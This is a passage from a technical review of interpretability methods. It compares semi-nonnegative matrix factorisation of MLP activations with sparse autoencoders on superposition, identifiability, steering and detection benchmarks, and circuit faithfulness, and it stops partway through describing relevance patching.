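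Superposition adds a different problem. Suppose five concepts are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and each token has exactly one of these concepts at some strength. This is a simple case of overcompleteness, meaning more features than dimensions, like the smallest networks in the toy-model experiments.

Three factors are enough to rebuild every token exactly with nonnegative coefficients. They could point, for example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The concept at 0 degrees then has its own factor. The concept at 72 degrees is 0.86 times the first factor plus 1.10 times the second, and the other three concepts are also mixtures of two factors. The squared error is already zero, so semi-NMF cannot lower it by finding the five concepts. Allowing five factors does not help, because the true directions are then only one of infinitely many exact solutions.

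With room for at least five latents, an L1 penalty on active latents singles out the true directions, which nonnegativity alone does not. If the dictionary is the five true directions, a token of strength 1 needs one latent with value 1, so its penalty is 1. With the three directions above, the penalty for the concept at 72 degrees is 0.86 + 1.10 = 1.96, and the average over the five concepts is 1.63. For any dictionary of unit vectors that reconstructs the token exactly, the penalty is at least 1, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The two are equal only when the vectors all point the same way, so a token reaches the minimum penalty only if the dictionary contains its concept's direction.

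This example is a problem for SNMF only if the concepts already overlap in the MLP activations. Suppose instead that the plane is in the residual stream, and that five neurons each write one of the five directions. The output has only two dimensions, but the activations have five, one for each concept, so five factors with one neuron each recover the concepts. Llama's MLP activations have 3.5 times as many dimensions as its residual stream, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart, but this does not show that the model represents them separately.

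More generally, k factors span at most k dimensions. The published runs use 100 to 400 factors, so they cover at most 0.7% to 2.8% of the dimensions of Llama's MLP activations and are far from overcomplete. With so few factors, the squared error has some influence on which ones are learned, because factors that explain the largest patterns in the data reduce it most. Concepts outside the factors' span are partly or completely lost. A factorisation of this size also cannot give thousands of concepts a factor each.

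With enough factors, exact reconstruction is uninformative because it is always possible. By Gillis and Kumar's theorem, d_a + 1 factors (14,337 in Llama) can always reconstruct the activations exactly if there is no neuron limit. A small dataset needs even fewer, because one factor per token, equal to that token's activations, also works. For 200 short sentences, that is about 4,000 factors.

The neuron limit rules out such copies if a token's activations involve more than 1% of the neurons, but it still allows a dictionary with two factors per neuron, one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. These 28,672 factors each use only one neuron and can rebuild any activations exactly with nonnegative coefficients, but they amount to a list of the neurons. If researchers scale SNMF to the widths of public SAEs, they will therefore need to limit how many factors can be active on each token,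 as SAEs already do.

### When there is only one answer

A penalty that favours the right features in one example may not do so in general. For sparse coding, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recovering the coefficients when the dictionary is known and recovering the dictionary itself.

If at most K concepts are active at once, an activation has only one possible set of coefficients for a given dictionary, provided that no set of 2K dictionary directions is linearly dependent. This is because two different sets of coefficients differ in at most 2K places. The five directions in the plane meet this condition for K = 1, because no two of them lie on the same line. They fail it for K = 2, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. For example, the directions at 72 and 288 degrees add up to 0.62 times the direction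 at 0 degrees. A token with the concepts at 72 and 288 degrees both at full strength therefore has the same activation as a token with only the concept at 0 degrees, at strength 0.62. Sparse coding would give the second description for both tokens.

Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more concepts. If the dictionary consists of N random directions, with K active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to K log(N/K). Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that for a million concepts with 100 active at once, about 920 dimensions are enough if one searches for the sparse coefficients. Reading each concept off with a fixed linear function would take about 20,000. Llama's residual stream has 4,096. Both figures are rough because they set an unknown constant in the formula to 1, and the directions in a trained model are not random. Still, the figures show that a model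 can store concepts as directions that a linear readout cannot recover accurately.

The dictionary itself is harder to recover. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that the data determine it if the concepts are sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Language often lacks this variety. Suppose "Paris" never occurs without "city", and the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing a token that has both concepts then incurs an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent of length 1 that points halfway between them represents the same token with a penalty of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with latents for "city" and "city and Paris together" than for one with the two original concepts.

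*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites a proof that the best dictionary for two such features merges them in this way, even with a perfect search for the coefficients. The study trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 features, and in the settings tested they neither merged the features nor recovered them. The SAEs soon learned to reconstruct the data well, but their directions then turned only slowly and incompletely towards the true ones. A theoretical analysis, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), concludes that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, but not in general.

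Newer SAE designs that avoid shrinkage still have this difficulty. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that correlated inputs and alternative overcomplete dictionaries can leave the answer ambiguous even when the latents have the right sizes.

NMF has its own uniqueness conditions. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) defines a factorisation as identifiable if every solution equals the true one up to the order and scale of the factors. The oldest condition, separability, when applied to the coefficients, requires each factor to be the only active one on at least one data point. A weaker condition, called sufficiently scattered, requires only that the data points spread widely enough across the nonnegative region. If both factor matrices are sufficiently scattered, the factorisation is unique. De Handschutter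 and colleagues call this condition necessary, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient.

The two matrices play different roles. The factors can be pictured as the edges of a cone that must contain all the data. If the data reach the edges, the factors cannot move closer together, and if the factors contain enough zeros, moving them further apart would make some of their weights negative.

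Semi-NMF allows negative weights, so the second barrier is gone, and the theorem does not apply. In the weekday example, ordinary NMF with two factors has only one solution, the two days themselves. Semi-NMF also accepts (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2), and infinitely many other pairs that lie further apart. If each factor may use at most two neurons, only three solutions are left:

- the two days, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1)
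- Monday and the change from Monday to Tuesday, (0, −1, 1)
- Tuesday and the opposite change, (0, 1, −1)

In this small case, the neuron limit restores most of the uniqueness lost in semi-NMF, but a solution can still describe either two days or one day plus a difference. Where several solutions fit equally well, separate runs may find different ones.

### What one encoder step can compute

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE can have an amortisation gap, the difference between the best coefficients its one-step encoder can produce and the best that an unrestricted search would find. ("Amortised" refers to training one encoder for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each.)

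The five concepts in the plane already show such a gap for a ReLU encoder. Suppose each latent takes the dot product of the input with its concept's direction, multiplies it by 1.45, subtracts 0.45 and applies ReLU. For a concept of strength 1, the correct latent has value 1 and the others are zero. At strength 0.5, the correct latent has value 0.28 instead of 0.5. At strength 2, it has value 2.45 instead of 2, and the two neighbouring latents wrongly turn on at 0.45. No other weights fix this, because a latent that is right at every strength needs a bias of zero, and every reading direction in the plane that responds positively to one concept also responds positively to at least one of its neighbours. A TopK encoder with K = 1 avoids the problem because the correct concept always has the largest dot product.

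O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose N concepts share fewer than N dimensions, M, and up to K of them can be active at once, where K is at least 2. Even when M is large enough for a search to recover the coefficients, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have a gap. This is because the linear map starts from only M dimensions, so its N outputs cannot vary independently, and the nonlinearity is too simple to correct this for every sparse combination. The theorem covers all possible sparse inputs, so it does not contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can succeed on particular distributions.

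The theorem does not give the size of the gap. In O'Neill and colleagues' basic experiment, with 16 artificial concepts in 8 dimensions and 3 active at once, sparse coding with a search for each input recovered the coefficients more than 10% better than an SAE, measured by their correlation with the true ones. The results were less clear on GPT-2 small, where the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on the residual stream. They had GPT-4o write an explanation of each feature, then predict from it which examples would activate the feature. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, but 0.83 for a version whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. A stronger encoder can therefore help, but a full search did not, possibly because the researchers had not tuned it for data of this size.

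Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that an SAE's dictionary is a bigger problem than its encoder. They created artificial data with up to 10,000 concepts and tested the methods on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. With the true dictionary, a separate search for each input was enough to predict, with about 97% accuracy, whether a chosen concept was strong, even on the new combinations. With a trained SAE's dictionary, the same search did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. Classical dictionary learning found better directions with a few hundred concepts, but at 5,000 concepts its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

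They also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers reached 95.8% accuracy using the coefficients from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% using a TopK SAE and 95.6% using the raw activations. A direct measurement in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also suggests a small gap. A search chose about 82% of the same latents as the trained encoder of one parameter-saving design, and refitting the coefficients lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. Replacing the encoder is therefore unlikely to fix an SAE that has learned the wrong features.

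SNMF largely avoids this limit during training because it adjusts every token's coefficients over many iterations with all the factors present. It loses this advantage on new text because the cosine score is also a one-step readout. The score also lacks the learned reading direction and threshold that an SAE uses to reduce interference between similar features.

### Kinds of "direction-only" concepts

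The phrase "exists only as a direction" covers several situations, and the two methods differ in only some of them. One is superposition, where the MLP activations contain more concepts than they have dimensions. A factorisation with fewer factors than concepts cannot give each concept its own factor. A wide SAE has room for all of them, but it is not guaranteed to find the right ones. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, in at least three ways.

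In the simplest case, the concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, like (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neuron groups can describe this pair well, but they do poorly when each concept involves thousands of neurons. If a concept's weights over Llama's 14,336 neurons follow a normal distribution, the largest 1% of them carry only 8% of the squared length. Keeping only those weights leaves a factor with a cosine of 0.29 to the original direction. An SAE on the same activations isn't restricted to a small group of neurons, so it could represent the concept exactly. It still needs the concepts to be rarely active, because otherwise its sparsity penalty can't help it find their directions.

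A second possibility is that the model represents a concept nonlinearly. For example, a value between 0 and 1 along some direction might mean one thing, and a value between 1 and 2 another. Both methods describe an activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so both would find one feature at different strengths and miss that there are two concepts. Some evidence suggests that magnitude can matter in this way. Scaling up the activations of one layer in an image network changed how later layers processed the image. But the success of steering suggests that language models store much of their information linearly. The weekday circle is linear, so it is not an example of this possibility.

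The third possibility is that there are no separate features to find. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have about a million joint patterns, and a network could memorise a million facts by giving each its own arbitrary pattern. Each neuron would then be on for about half of the facts, without representing anything those facts have in common. SNMF and SAEs could still compress such activations, but the resulting features would have no meaning beyond the list of facts that use them. Mathematical constructions of this kind often need weights more precise than real networks can store, so training probably does not produce them in pure form. An approximate version is most plausible where a model has to memorise large amounts of unstructured data.

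Any of these cases can also be hard to distinguish from a concept that the researcher does not know. Activation along a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system would rise when the system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. The direction would look polysemantic to someone who has never studied thermodynamics.

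## Evidence from tests of detection and steering

Researchers mostly judge features by two tests. A detection test checks whether a feature is more active on text about its concept than on other text. A steering test adds the feature to the residual stream while the model generates text, and checks whether the text moves towards the concept. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) provides the main comparison of SNMF and SAEs on both tests. Shafran and colleagues presented a later version of the paper under a new title at the ACL conference in July 2026.

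### Detecting a concept in new text

A detection test needs a label for each feature. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label SNMF factors from their top passages, instructing it to find the simplest connection between the tokens and allowing it to use the surrounding words only if the tokens had nothing in common. They then had a language model write five "activating" sentences that express the labelled concept and five "neutral" sentences on unrelated topics.

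Each sentence gets the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any of its tokens. The detection score compares the averages:

score = log(average over activating sentences / average over neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.41 (using the natural logarithm). A positive score means the feature matches the activating sentences better. Because the score depends only on the ratio of the averages, 0.03 and 0.02 would give the same result, although a match this weak would be much less useful.

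In most layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the SNMF factors had a positive score. With 100 factors, SNMF did about as well as or better than public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it scored higher than SAEs of equal size that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same activations. Scores were especially high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suggest that activations there mix fewer concepts because they have passed through fewer attention layers.

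The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature with a meaningless label would still get a positive score about half the time. If half of the factors tracked their labels perfectly and the other half had meaningless labels, about 75% would score positive.

The neutral sentences also make the test easy. A polysemantic factor that responds to both weekdays and tennis would score well with a label that mentions only weekdays, because neutral sentences on random topics rarely mention tennis. A harder test would include sentences chosen to trigger a feature wrongly, such as ones about financial banks for a feature labelled "river banks".

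Several choices could favour SNMF over the public SAEs. The SNMF factors come from sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, and the test sentences are also machine-written, whereas the public SAEs are trained on ordinary text. The labels for the public SAEs also come from a different source, Neuronpedia. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that SNMF's higher scores may come partly from Y, which links each factor directly to its text.

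The cosine score also leaves out an SAE's reading direction and threshold, because a latent that was inactive on all the neutral sentences would make the ratio infinite. But the threshold is meant to keep latents inactive on unrelated text, so the test does not measure one of the strengths of SAEs.

Raising the number of factors from 100 to 400 improved detection in most layers but worsened it in layer 12 of Gemma. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this layer may contain fewer meaningful concepts than there are factors. The gains in other layers may have occurred because some factors came close to copying the activations of one word. If the 200 training sentences contain about 4,000 tokens, there are only about ten tokens per factor. A factor that copied one word's activations would detect that word precisely, but this would not show that it represents anything more general.

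### Steering towards a concept

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added a multiple of the feature's direction while it wrote a continuation. A small multiple has no effect, and a large one produces gibberish. The researchers chose the multiples separately for each feature, searching for those that produced seven target values of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

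This makes the comparison fairer, because features differ widely in the steering strength they need. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested SAE latents over a fixed range of strengths, after discarding those with almost no effect on the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining latents in layer 20 and 46% of those in layer 36 did not steer at any strength in the range. A benchmark with fixed strengths would count these latents as failures, even if some would have worked at a higher strength.

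Shafran and colleagues tested both the direction f and its opposite, −f, because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. Each feature had eight continuations for every combination of seven targets and two signs, or 112 completions in total.

GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

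overall = 2 / (1/concept + 1/fluency)

A text with a concept score of 2 and a fluency score of 0.5 gets an overall score of 0.8, while a text with 1 on both gets 1.0. If either score is zero, the overall score is zero. For each feature, the researchers kept the best result over the 14 combinations of target and sign.

The tests compared four kinds of features in layers 0, 8, 16, 23 and 31 of Llama and layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 25 of Gemma. The features were all 100 factors from SNMF, all 100 latents from an SAE of the same size, 100 randomly chosen latents from a public SAE on the MLP output, and directions from difference-in-means, a supervised method.

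Difference-in-means starts from a concept that the researcher already knows. It averages the activations over text that expresses the concept, averages them over text that does not, and subtracts:

w = average(positive tokens) − average(negative tokens)

Shafran and colleagues used 72 sentences of each kind and computed directions separately for the SNMF concepts and the SAE concepts.

SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and it often equalled or beat difference-in-means. Overall scores were lower in early layers because steering there damaged fluency, especially in layer 0, although it expressed the concept fairly strongly. The damage occurs because every later layer has to process the altered activations.

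The result against difference-in-means is striking because that method uses labelled examples of the concept. Shafran and colleagues attribute it to noise, since the method averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and most tokens in a sentence about Monday have nothing to do with Monday.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 72 positive sentences has 20 tokens and only one of them carries the concept, at strength s. Averaging over the tokens reduces that strength to s/20. If the tokens vary independently around their average by a typical distance D, the random part of w has a length of about D√(2/1440), or 0.037D. The cosine between w and the concept's direction is then about 0.80 if s = D, and 0.56 if s = D/2. SNMF can avoid much of this dilution because a factor's coefficients are high only on tokens that use it.

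### What the labels mean in late layers

The steering scores depend on what the judge looks for. In early layers, the label describes the text that activates the feature, as in the detection test. In later layers, Shafran and colleagues project the feature's direction onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, and have a language model describe the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens. They do this because earlier work found that such labels describe late-layer features better.

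A late-layer steering score therefore partly measures whether adding a direction that promotes certain tokens leads the model to write those tokens. A factor that is active on text about rivers but promotes words about banking could score well as a river feature in the detection test and as a banking feature in the steering test. Good results on both tests do not show that a factor represents the same concept at its input and output.

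All the methods get their late-layer labels in this way, so the rule does not obviously favour SNMF over SAEs. It does change the role of difference-in-means, because that label also comes from the tokens the direction promotes, and the judge may therefore be scoring for something other than the concept in the 72 positive sentences.

Testing −f raises a related problem because coefficients in both SNMF and SAEs are nonnegative, so a feature can only add its direction to the reconstructed activations. If −f gives the best result, the feature's score reflects the effect of a direction that the feature never contributes to the reconstruction.

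### How size and selection affect the result

The equal-sized SAE gives the cleanest comparison, but 100 latents is unusually few for an SAE. The TopK versions also had to reconstruct each token's activations from at most 3, 5 or 10 latents, while SNMF could use all 100 factors for each token.

Shafran and colleagues put serious effort into this baseline, but they chose among the trained versions by sparsity and how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions (for Gemma, only by the predictions), not by steering. They expect small SAEs could do better with more tuning. The result is good evidence that SNMF is the better choice for someone with 200 sentences who wants 100 features, but it provides little evidence about SAEs of normal size.

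Although the public SAEs are wide enough and were trained on enough data, the comparison uses a random sample of only 100 of their tens of thousands of latents. This sample estimates the quality of the average latent reasonably well, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs the best latent for that concept, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good one. The 100 SNMF factors are the entire result of fitting the largest patterns in sentences written to display 20 clear concepts, whereas the sampled SAE latents may include many that are rare or hard to describe. The sampling therefore probably lowers the SAE scores relative to SNMF.

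Difference-in-means could correct for some of this, because the researchers computed its directions for both sets of concepts. If it steers equally well towards the SNMF concepts and the SAE concepts, neither set is easier, and the gap between SNMF and the SAEs reflects the features themselves. If it steers better towards the SNMF concepts, part of the gap comes from easier targets.

Reporting the best of 14 settings raises every method's score. Suppose a feature has no real effect, and the ratings of its completions have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over eight completions then has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the highest of 14 such averages will be about 0.30 above the true value. This makes weak features look better than they are. It doesn't favour SNMF if all methods are equally noisy, but it would favour a method whose results vary more between settings. Selecting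 the setting on one half of the completions and scoring it on the other half would remove the bias.

The language model used as a judge is another source of error, since its ratings may favour one method. If a method tends to produce broad labels such as "verbs of action", the judge will rate the concept as present in more texts, including unsteered ones.

The main tests use at most 400 factors, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at the scale of SAEs. With more factors, a factorisation has to account for rarer patterns, which may be harder to label and use for steering.

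Shafran and colleagues went slightly further in an experiment on hierarchy, factoring activations into 500 narrow factors and then into 200 broader ones. They linked each broad "parent" to the narrow "children" that contribute most to it, then added each feature to the model and recorded which tokens became more likely. In Llama, parents promoted 46% of the tokens that their children promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly matched features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. Part of this overlap follows from the algebra, since a parent is approximately a weighted sum of narrow factors and should have some of their effects. The experiment shows that 500 factors still have specific effects on the output, but it includes no comparison with SAEs.

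### How strong are the baselines?

Beating an SAE and difference-in-means is stronger evidence if those methods steer well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both against prompting and finetuning on 500 concepts per layer, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for public SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The methods that read or edit activations, including SAEs and difference-in-means, worked on the residual stream.

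The detection test in AxBench is harder than the one for SNMF because its negative examples include words related to the concept but used in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In the steering test, the models answered ten ordinary instructions for each concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half, which avoids the selection bias described above.

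| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference-in-means beat SAEs on both tests, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. Shafran and colleagues call it a strong supervised baseline, and it did better than most methods that simply add a direction. ReFT-r1 also learns a single direction per concept, but trains it to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means, so beating difference-in-means doesn't show that a factor is close to the best direction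 for its concept.

Shafran and colleagues also computed difference-in-means on MLP outputs, which contain only what one layer adds, while AxBench used the whole residual stream. Using the same site for all methods is fair, but it may handicap a supervised method that could otherwise use information from every earlier layer. The two studies' steering scores are not directly comparable, because the models and prompts differ and only AxBench's score includes relevance to the instruction.

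The SAE's detection scores also depend heavily on the labels given to its latents. For the row with labelled data, Wu and colleagues searched the whole dictionary for the latent that best separated the training examples, which raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 without changing the SAE. The dictionary contained good detectors for many of these concepts, but the published labels pointed to other latents. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor SAE results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling, which often produces labels about single tokens and misses more abstract concepts.

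Word counts did nearly as well as the best methods without using the model's activations, so a method can solve much of the detection test just by recognising words. The same probably applies to the SNMF test, because its labelling instructions favour connections between individual tokens. A high detection score shows that a feature follows certain words, but not whether it captures anything about how the model processes them.

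Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, and choosing an SAE feature that was better at detection slightly lowered the steering score. A probe is trained only to find a direction along which the two classes differ, regardless of how that direction affects later layers.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

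In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes next, and score latents on each role.

To compute the scores, they first project a latent's decoder direction onto the vocabulary and keep the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

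P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is how much the amplification increases P. Because the vocabulary is large, the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is mostly the probability the model assigns to the token.

One of their examples is a latent in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

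Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and latents in the layers between scored low on both. Latents rarely scored high on both.

They then steered with these latents and counted how many of the top 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average count was between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the latents with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average by around 0.4, whereas removing the same number at random made no significant difference. The discarded latents therefore averaged about 0.3. Some improvement was to be expected, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

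AxBench provides a more independent test, with its own labels and judge. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues report a steering score of 0.546 for latents with an output score of at least 0.1, compared with 0.191 for SAEs in the original study. For layer 31, the scores are 0.470 and 0.140. At layer 31, the filtered latents scored higher than every other method that edits activations along a single direction, including ReFT-r1 at 0.401. Prompting scored much higher, at 1.07 for both layers.

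Selection accounts for only part of the improvement. Without any filter, Arad and colleagues' latents already scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31, which accounts for about 29% and 75% of the gain in those layers. That part of the gain must come from some other difference between the two set-ups, possibly how Arad and colleagues amplified latents or chose the strength.

The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts. In AxBench, each concept belongs to one latent, so discarding a latent discards its concept. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 were scored on all 500 concepts, including any that are difficult for every method. The filter identifies which latents are good for steering, but the improvement over the other methods may be smaller when all are scored on the same concepts.

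Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and searched for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They discarded pairs of tag and latent if the latent had an output score below 0.001, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each by cross-validation. With these latents, SAEs came close to the AxBench score for LoRA but fell short of prompting. As with Arad and colleagues' filter, keeping the best matches leaves out concepts for which the SAE has no good latent.

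Jørgensen and Hansen also found that latents they selected only by the text that activates them were surprisingly good at steering towards their labels. This may not contradict the finding that input and output roles rarely coincide, because the two studies measure input differently. For example, a latent that is active throughout a post about baseball could have a low input score if its top tokens vary, but still push the model towards writing about baseball.

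These results affect the comparison with SNMF. If most latents in a public SAE steer badly, a random sample of 100 will give a low average even when the dictionary contains excellent steering directions. In late layers, labels based on promoted tokens partly reduce this disadvantage, since the judge no longer scores a latent on whether it produces the concept it responds to. In early layers, the labels come from activating text and most latents act as input features, so the labels do not reduce the disadvantage. A fairer test would apply the same output score to SNMF factors and SAE latents, then compare them on the same concepts.

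### What a steering win says about expressiveness

Steering with an SNMF factor adds the vector f = W_V z to the residual stream. An SAE latent could have exactly the same direction. SNMF's better steering scores therefore reflect differences in which directions each method found and how researchers selected and labelled them. The scores cannot be evidence that groups of neurons express something SAE latents cannot.

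The scores are evidence against the opposite worry, that small groups of neurons are too limited to be useful. Steering with these groups works for a range of concepts, so some concepts have usable directions in the restricted set that the groups can produce.

It is harder to say how close these are to the directions that the model itself uses, because steering can work even when the match is poor. Suppose a factor has a cosine of 0.29 with the true direction of a concept, as found earlier for a concept spread over the whole layer. Adding 3.4 times as much of the factor as would be needed of the true direction supplies the full amount of the concept, but also adds an unrelated vector 3.3 times as long as that amount. Steering could still succeed if the unrelated vector has little effect on later layers. The fluency score falls only when this vector damages the text.

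Steering also does not test the group of neurons itself. Many different lists of weights produce the same f, and the rest of the model receives only f, so a factor made of neurons that never activate together would steer just as well if it produced the same f. The comparison also has no baseline of single neurons or random neuron groups, even though single neurons can already promote related words. Testing whether the model relies on a particular group requires intervening on the neurons, as in circuit experiments.

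Because of how they choose their concepts, the tests give little evidence about what each method can express. The SNMF study tests SNMF only on concepts that its factors were found to represent. A concept that needs thousands of neurons, or that attention writes to the residual stream without any response from the MLP, would have no factor and so would never be tested. A low score for a concept also would not prove that a method cannot express it. In AxBench, the average for SAEs in layer 31 was 0.140, but Arad and colleagues obtained 0.387 without filtering the latents or training a new dictionary.

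## Evidence from circuits: how many neurons or latents carry a behaviour

Circuit experiments intervene on the units themselves, whereas steering uses a factor's direction. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Its nodes can be neurons, SAE latents or larger parts such as attention heads, and one neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. If a few hundred neurons are enough to account for a behaviour, the concepts behind it are not spread thinly across whole MLP layers.

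To test a circuit, researchers ablate nodes, which means overwriting their values with zero or with their average over a dataset. They choose a measure m of the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the measure after ablating every node outside the circuit, and m(nothing) is the measure after ablating every node. Completeness is the same fraction, but with the circuit ablated and the other nodes kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If m is 3.3 with only the circuit kept, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8, and if m is 0.85 with only the circuit ablated, its completeness is 0.1.

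### SAE circuits and their error terms

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer, with 64 latents per dimension. They studied subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete".

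Ablating every node separately would take too long, so they estimated each node's effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ (change in the node's value) × (gradient of m with respect to that value)

The change is between a sentence and the same sentence with the other grammatical number ("The parent" instead of "The parents"). Because the gradient varies between the two values, it is averaged over ten points between them, a technique called integrated gradients. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit.

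Fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE circuit explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few of these nodes destroyed the behaviour, compared with hundreds of neurons. However, the "neurons" were coordinates of the same sites as the SAEs. Those sites have no privileged basis, so the baseline was a set of mostly arbitrary axes, and the comparison is not clear evidence for learned features.

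The SAE circuits also include each SAE's reconstruction error, which Marks and colleagues treat as a single node. This error made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Each error node is a whole vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so counting it as equal to one neuron makes the SAE circuit look smaller than it is. The error also can't be interpreted, since it consists of whatever the latents missed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with neurons is unfair and repeat it without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing only the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

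However, the error terms do not seem able to produce agreement on their own, because ablating a few latents destroyed it even with every error term left in place. Both the latents and the error terms are necessary for agreement.

Learned features can also be useful for reasons other than giving a small circuit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then read the latents in its circuit and removed those unrelated to the profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while removing neurons instead gave 75.5%. The method depends on a person being able to tell what each unit is for, which faithfulness doesn't measure. This comparison also used the weak neuron baseline.

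### Two changes that closed the gap

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. Their SAEs came from Llama Scope and had eight latents per dimension. They included error terms in a circuit if the terms scored highly enough.

The first change was to move the neuron baseline from the MLP outputs to the MLP activations, before the output matrix W_V, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller at equal quality. One reason is that the MLP output is a sum over neurons. Each active neuron adds its whole output vector, which changes thousands of output coordinates slightly, so a behaviour that depends on ten neurons can look as if it depends on all 4,096 coordinates. Consistent with this, a few neurons had much larger estimated effects than the rest when measured at the activations,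 and they accounted for most of the total effect.

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP (relevance patching), which alters the backward pass, where gradients are calculated back from the output, but not the forward pass, which produces the output. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant computed from the sentence being processed. It does this for the scale in layer normalisation, the weights attention uses to mix earlier tokens, and SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLP.

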